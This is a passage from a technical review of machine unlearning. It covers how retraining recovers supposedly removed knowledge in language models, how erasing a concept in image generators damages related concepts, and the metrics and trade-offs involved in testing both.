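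Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of fact it had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones taken out. In each case, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They applied RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. The main results use settings that cost at most 5 percent of the accuracy on retained questions. The recovery rate is

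accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

Recovered accuracy was at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy for all three methods on all three kinds of fact. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25 percent accuracy. If the original model scored 65 percent, a ratio of 88 percent would mean an accuracy of 57 percent, which is still about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

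Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years. Retraining also undid RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, once Deeb and Roger tried enough training settings.

Results differed for facts the model had learned only through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning to remove them. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was under 35 percent for the other two methods, which is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the answers. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU also add invented facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than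 it is for ordinary knowledge.

Retraining on T might undo only a general habit of withholding answers. To test this, the researchers built a model that hid some people's birth years but still gave others'. They taught it the years with the later half of the layers frozen, then froze the earlier half and ran the unlearning in the later half. The earlier layers did not change during unlearning, so they must still have held the knowledge. Accuracy on the hidden years was 35 percent after unlearning and 83 percent after retraining on T.

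High recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but low recovery does not prove that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different place, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, where training on half of the tasks improves performance on the other half.

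### Retracing the path of erasure

In a large model, nobody can see which weights bring the knowledge back. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks, where those weights can be identified. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)". Each bracketed clause represents a concept, and researchers can read the clauses from the first layer's weights.

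They erased one clause in three ways: gradient ascent, a task vector, and distillation into a student that saw no examples of it. Then they trained the networks further on examples of the erased clause, of the other clauses, or of all of them. The table gives the median number of epochs until a network recognised 80 percent of the erased clause's examples. The percentages in brackets show how many networks did not reach 80 percent within 60 epochs.

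| Method | Erased clause | Other clauses only | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54%) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17%) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | – (100%) | – (100%) |

After erasure by gradient ascent or a task vector, the network often came to recognise the clause again without a single example of it. This happened because both methods had changed the weights just enough to stop the network from recognising the clause. The cosine distance between the weights' pattern for the clause before and after erasure was at most 0.02, where 0 means an identical direction. For distillation, the distance was about 1, which means that the student had no trace of the old pattern.

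Kodama and colleagues also tracked where the weights went after erasure with a task vector. Let d₀ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and d the change during further training. They split d into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and computed the share

‖parallel part‖ / ‖d‖.

If d₀ is (1, 0) and d is (0.3, 0.04), the share is 0.99. For a clause of four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, even when the training data were unrelated to the erased clause, so random drift does not explain the recovery. Training on the other clauses moved the weights along the line of the erasure, apparently because the clauses share features, and restoring those features for one clause restores them for the others.

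Two details slightly weaken this account. The share ignores direction, so moving further from the original would score just as high, although the return of the clause makes that unlikely. The recovery threshold counts only hits, so a network that classed every input as positive would meet it. Samanta and colleagues' negative controls catch that mistake.

Conversely, slow relearning can reflect a network that has become hard to teach. In the distillation experiments, the students failed to learn the clause from the full data, which included examples of it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the students' weights had settled into a pattern for the other clauses that left little room for another.

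### Stored knowledge or easy learning

Feng and colleagues doubt that relearning tests measure the knowledge left in a model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on any information about them. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right answer without the facts, much as the longest option in WMDP is often the right one. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

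Relearning also depends on the form of the training data. Feng and colleagues found that it generally took fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the data used for unlearning. After NPO, accuracy on WMDP returned to its old level when they scored the answers by letter, but not when they scored them by text. On its own, the recovery in letter scores may show only that the model has resumed answering multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless training text brought forgotten facts back when its sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones, even if they were about other people, while text about the same people in a different form did not.

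Some recoveries are too large to explain in this way. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a model scored 29.9 percent on the WMDP biosecurity questions after unlearning with RMU. Training on five samples from the retain set, which could hardly teach the answers to hundreds of biology questions, raised its score to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4.

Comparing the unlearned model with one that was never taught the concept settles many of these doubts. The tester gives both models the same further training and counts only how much more the unlearned model gains. Deeb and Roger did this for the random birth years. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after training on T, so learning the answers to some questions helped little with the others.

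*Erased, but Not Gone* applies the control to relearning speed. It measures how many epochs of training on five pictures from the forgotten class image classifiers need before they recognise 90 percent of that class's test pictures.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
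| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Models unlearned with SSD or POUR-D relearned the class faster than models trained without it, and stayed more accurate on the other classes. SCRUB's models relearned it fastest but no longer recognised any other class, so their speed is not evidence of stored knowledge. Of the four methods, Amnesiac produced models whose activations differed most from those of the retrained models, yet these models never relearned the class. A large difference from retrained models therefore doesn't necessarily make a class easy to recover.

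A never-taught model also lacks practice with the question, which could explain part of its disadvantage. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by comparing facts the model had once learned, facts it had never learned, and questions for which it had learned a wrong answer. The model relearned once-learned facts faster than it learned new ones, by 0.17 on the paper's logarithmic scale. Prior training on a wrong answer gave no advantage over never-learned facts (−0.002), so familiarity with the question doesn't explain the effect. The evidence is modest, because only two of the three confidence intervals for the main effect in this comparison excluded zero.

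Swapping parts between models can show where such a trace is. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model learned German and then lost it while learning another language, as a child adopted abroad might. It relearned German faster than models that had never been trained on it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers swapped its earliest layers with those of a model never trained on German, which suggests that the first model had retained some information about the sounds of German but little about its words or grammar.

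Even with a control, relearning speed is an indirect measure of whether the concept remains. Changing a model's weights without changing the function they compute can reverse which of two models relearns faster, and Dolgova and colleagues proved that models with identical outputs can diverge after one more training step. An unlearning method could therefore pass a speed test by making the model hard to train instead of removing the concept. Deeb and Roger's test is less vulnerable to this problem because they search over training settings and measure the accuracy reached rather than the speed.

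For large language models, making a control model that was never taught the concept usually requires another full training run. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a rare example of such a control. Without one, testers can still compare unlearning methods, as Suslik and colleagues did when they found that less knowledge returned when EMBER was added. This comparison shows which method is more durable, but not how close either comes to removing the concept.

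## Measuring the damage to related concepts

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the three methods that best kept an erased concept from returning also damaged other concepts the most. The damage is usually worst in closely related concepts, such as donkeys when the target is horses, so testers have to decide which related concepts to check.

### Choosing and scoring neighbours

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, present EraseBench, a benchmark for image generators with over 100 concepts. It covers four kinds of neighbour:

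- objects that look alike, such as tigers when the target is cats
- artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne when the target is Van Gogh
- members of the same broader group, such as guppies when the target is goldfish
- things people usually name together, such as the sun and the moon

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, find neighbours automatically. They generate pictures of every candidate, turn the pictures into vectors with an image encoder, and average the vectors for each candidate. They then take the five candidates whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's.

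*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, by Wang and colleagues, finds a target's neighbours by comparing the generator's own activations instead. For each target, the paper takes ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls, and keeps the candidates whose average activations are closest to the target's. Many of these neighbours, like mare for horse, are subtypes that should be removed along with the target. All five neighbours for dog are subtypes: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. EraseBench handles this better for cats, because it counts "kitten" and "tabby" as part of the target. A person has to check any automatic list against the removal request.

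A common score is neighbour preservation, the average over all neighbours of

accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning.

If a classifier recognised 80 percent of donkeys before unlearning and 60 percent after, and 90 percent of zebras before and 45 percent after, the score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 63 percent. Computing the same score for unrelated controls shows whether the damage is limited to related concepts.

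Damage to a few related concepts barely changes the score on a general benchmark. If the benchmark covers 1,000 concepts and an edit destroys five of them, the average falls by at most half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods and found that 12 preserved over 85 percent of accuracy on unrelated controls, but some of these lost over 40 percent on related concepts. For language models, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* builds test questions from keywords in the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026) cite it in *PreUnlearn* as evidence that MMLU can miss such damage.

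Erasing a concept can also damage distant ones. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that damage was mostly limited to related concepts, with two exceptions, "bell cote" and "oboe". The generator drew these correctly only about 60 percent of the time before any erasure, and they were sensitive to the erasure of any concept. A good test set therefore includes some concepts that the original model draws unreliably.

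### How much damage existing methods do

The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept in EraseBench pictures. AdvUnlearn and Receler both train against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
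| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Erasure damaged the styles of similar artists more than it damaged similar objects. UCE did the least damage but also left the most of the object it was meant to erase. Testing whether related concepts are still recognizable misses part of the damage. After UCE erased cats, pictures of related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on a score for freedom from visible distortion.

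Amara and colleagues tried to protect concepts related to "cat" by adding them to the retain set one at a time. This reduced the distortion in pictures of those concepts but did not eliminate it, and cats gradually reappeared in the pictures the model generated.

FADE, the method from Thakral and colleagues, trains an adapter with three losses. The first makes the model's noise prediction for the target closer to its old predictions for the neighbours than to its old prediction for the target. The second pulls the target's prediction towards that of a neutral concept, and the third keeps the neighbours' predictions unchanged. The next table shows a classifier's accuracy after each method erased the Welsh springer spaniel.

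| Requested breed | Before | ESD | SPM | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh springer spaniel (erased) | 99.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
| English springer | 89.7% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 89.9% |
| Brittany spaniel | 95.4% | 0.0% | 54.6% | 81.9% |
| Cocker spaniel | 98.9% | 40.0% | 84.1% | 98.8% |

Human judges rated FADE less favourably than the classifier did. According to the supplement to *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, they gave it 52 percent for erasure and 70 percent for preserving neighbouring concepts across the study, compared with 73 and 37 percent for ESD. The classifier may have been unreliable on an edited model's pictures because it had learned the breeds from the original generator's pictures. The judges may have struggled to tell spaniel breeds apart. FADE still had the best balance between erasure and preservation of the six methods they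 rated, but it did not erase as cleanly as the classifier suggested.

### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this damage entirely, because the regions that concepts occupy in activation space overlap. They widen each region by a small radius ρ and define the entanglement coefficient as

κ = volume of the target's region that other regions share / volume of the target's region.

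Nobody can compute these volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so they estimate κ from samples:

1. Run 50 prompts for each concept, using the same templates and changing only the concept's name.
2. Record the activation at a middle cross-attention layer at step 25 of 50, averaged over the positions in the picture.
3. Set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
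4. Count the share of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within ρ.

The estimated coefficient is 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. The order is fairly stable across layers and steps, but the values vary. Castle's coefficient is 0.77 at step 10 and 0.72 in the newer generator SDXL. The coefficient can therefore help rank targets within one model, but a value means little on its own.

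### The bound and its proof

Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be the preservation error, the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The theorem rests on two stated assumptions:

- Smoothness: the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most L times the distance between two activations, even when one comes from the original model and the other from the edited one.
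- Minimum displacement: an edit that erases the target must move every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If ε = 0.05 and L = 2 (a value chosen for illustration), the preservation error for horses, where κ = 0.81, must be at least 0.81 × 0.95/2, or about 0.38. For castles, where κ = 0.27, the minimum is about 0.13. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible whenever κ is above zero.

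The proof starts from a prompt in the horse region. The original model draws a horse, and the edited one does so with probability at most 0.05. The probability falls by at least 0.95, so by smoothness the activation moves by at least 0.95/2 = 0.475. The proof then assumes that at least 81 percent of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that these activations move at least as far. Multiplying 0.475 by 0.81 gives the bound.

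The theorem depends on the claim that erasure must move every target activation. But a filter that discards finished pictures of horses moves no activations, and an edit to a later layer leaves the measured layer's response to its input unchanged. Smoothness between the two models also fails in such cases, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Wang and colleagues measured six methods for erasing horses and found that each moved the target's activations by about 6 to 16 units on average, but an average can't show that every activation moved. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embedding when the image is generated, moved a later layer's activations too little to detect, yet it removed 83 percent of directly requested targets. Wang and colleagues also tested smoothness by comparing different prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares the same prompt in two models.

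The step from horses to other concepts is even weaker. The proof needs an extra assumption to treat κ, which is a share of the horse region, as equal to a share of the prompts for other concepts. Suppose the model knows 1,000 other concepts and only seven overlap with horses. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, they would make up only 0.7 percent of the prompts, and the minimum average shift would be about 0.003. The bound makes more sense if the average covers only concepts close to horses. Even then, a donkey prompt that never produced a horse need not shift just because its activation lies near that of a horse prompt.

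Finally, a shifted activation doesn't have to produce a worse picture. Smoothness limits how much a shift can change the picture but sets no minimum. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the trade-off, but measuring the size of the damage requires experiments.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with castle, cat, horse, bear and dog as targets. They used both direct prompts and indirect ones, which left out the target's name but included words that often occur with it in picture captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horse. The table covers 11 of the methods. SLD steers each denoising step away from the target, and SAFREE filters the prompt's embedding.

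| Method | Target removed, direct prompts | Target drawn, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.7% | 100% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% |
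| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 17.4% | 73.4% |
| SAeUron (without castle) | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |

The other two, CPE and TRUST, aim to spare other concepts. CPE removed 99.6 percent of targets and preserved 71.9 percent of neighbours, and TRUST managed 94.2 and 76.4. No method averaged above 90 percent on removal and above 80 on neighbours. (STEREO's results for the individual targets average 98.5 percent removal, not 99.8, which doesn't change the picture.)

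SEOT's average leakage of 24.5 percent is less than half the original model's, but SEOT failed completely on dogs. With indirect prompts, its model drew a dog 30 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the original. The classifier's 65 labels included "beagle" and "labrador", so a picture of a beagle could count as a successful removal.

The next table shows neighbour preservation for each target.

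| Target | κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 97.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the damage rises steadily from castle to dog. The activations follow the same trend, with STEREO shifting them by an average of 76 units for castle's neighbours and 257 for dog's. ESD's pictures show no such trend. It preserved dog's neighbours best of all, but it still produced a dog a quarter of the time when directly asked for one.

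The trend is hard to interpret because castle's neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, while dog's neighbours are all dogs. STEREO's 1.8 percent therefore partly reflects successful erasure. Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car as targets, and nearly all of each target's neighbours are kinds of that target. Averaged across four methods, preservation fell only from 65.0 percent for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 percent for car (κ = 0.83).

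In the results for individual targets, only three combinations of method and target exceeded both 90 percent removal and 80 percent preservation: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. The snake result is a dubious success, since the preserved neighbours were cobras, pythons and other snakes. STEREO scored poorly on castle, while AdvUnlearn removed castles just as completely and preserved far more, which indicates that much of STEREO's damage comes from the method itself.

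### Predicting damage in language models

Su and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the same topic, which is not surprising because gradient ascent tends to damage the whole model.

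They also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. Their target is the collateral damage ratio,

log(perplexity ratio on the tested text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set),

where each perplexity ratio is the value after unlearning divided by the value before. A ratio of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the tested text suffered as much as the forget set. The average figures above correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

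The predictor uses 80 properties of the two sets of text. The most informative was the distance between their average embeddings, and greater distances went with less damage. Su and colleagues tested the predictor on topics it had not seen, but they report conflicting results for how well it ranked the damage. For UNDIAL, one of their three unlearning methods, they give rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. The predictor must be trained on many completed unlearning runs, so it is most useful to a developer who expects many unlearning requests.

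### How far better methods can reduce the trade-off

The opposing view is that overlap makes selective removal difficult, but that methods can still improve a lot, for example by separating the features better. Lin and colleagues proved that removal is selective when other queries barely resemble the target's concepts, and PISCES kept 84 to 88 percent of the original score on similar subjects. A linear map can even separate two overlapping directions unless they lie on the same line, though it then amplifies other signals.

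The comparisons support part of this view. TRUST and SalUn removed about the same share of targets, but accuracy on neighbouring concepts was 18 percentage points higher with TRUST. FADE preserved spaniel concepts that ESD destroyed. Overlap between concepts can't by itself explain differences this large between methods applied to the same model.

Unlearning can still damage related concepts in a newer model. ESD removed 75 to 78 percent of dogs from each of three models, but it preserved 93.5 percent of the neighbours in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77.1 percent in SDXL and 35.6 percent in FLUX, a newer generator with a different design. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between the five targets and their neighbours in FLUX's text encoder, so separation there was not enough to protect the neighbours. But they trained ESD with different settings on each model, so the comparison doesn't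 isolate the effect of the design.

Context-dependent removal changes the response to a harmful request and leaves harmless uses of the same concept alone. The proof does not cover this case, because an edit that can tell a donkey prompt from a horse prompt can leave the donkey prompt where it is. Ronchetti protects the main directions of harmless activations. In the edited layers, these directions took up only 8 percent of the dimensions on average, which left most of the dimensions free for the edit.

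Even with room for an edit, general knowledge fell in every setting where hazardous knowledge fell substantially. In Granite, protecting directions that cover 99 percent of the harmless activations' squared length instead of 95 percent raised the MMLU score from 32.3 to 43.3 percent, but it also raised the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 28.1 to 33.3 percent. Nonlinear erasers have a similar trade-off, which worsens as the attribute becomes more strongly associated with the task. Better methods have reduced the trade-off, but none of these experiments eliminated it for a strongly entangled concept.

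### Choosing a point on the trade-off

A developer can start by listing the concepts to remove, including subtypes, and those to keep. They can then decide whether leakage or damage to neighbouring concepts would be worse, set a limit on it, and choose the method and strength that do best on the other measure within that limit. If leakage through indirect prompts must stay below 10 percent, AdvUnlearn preserves the most neighbours of the 11 methods in the table. If the developer needs to preserve at least 80 percent of neighbours, UCE leaks the least, at 10.5 percent.

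For dangerous knowledge, developers should normally set a limit on leakage, measured with the strongest prompts available, even if legitimate users then need a separate model. For a painter's style, an occasional imitation may matter less than losing the ability to imitate a whole school of painting. The EraseBench results favour UCE for this case, because similar artists fell only from 69 to 61 percent, while the erased artist fell from 72 to 21 percent. These are averages over 15 artists, so a company would still need to test the artists most similar to the painter it wants to erase.
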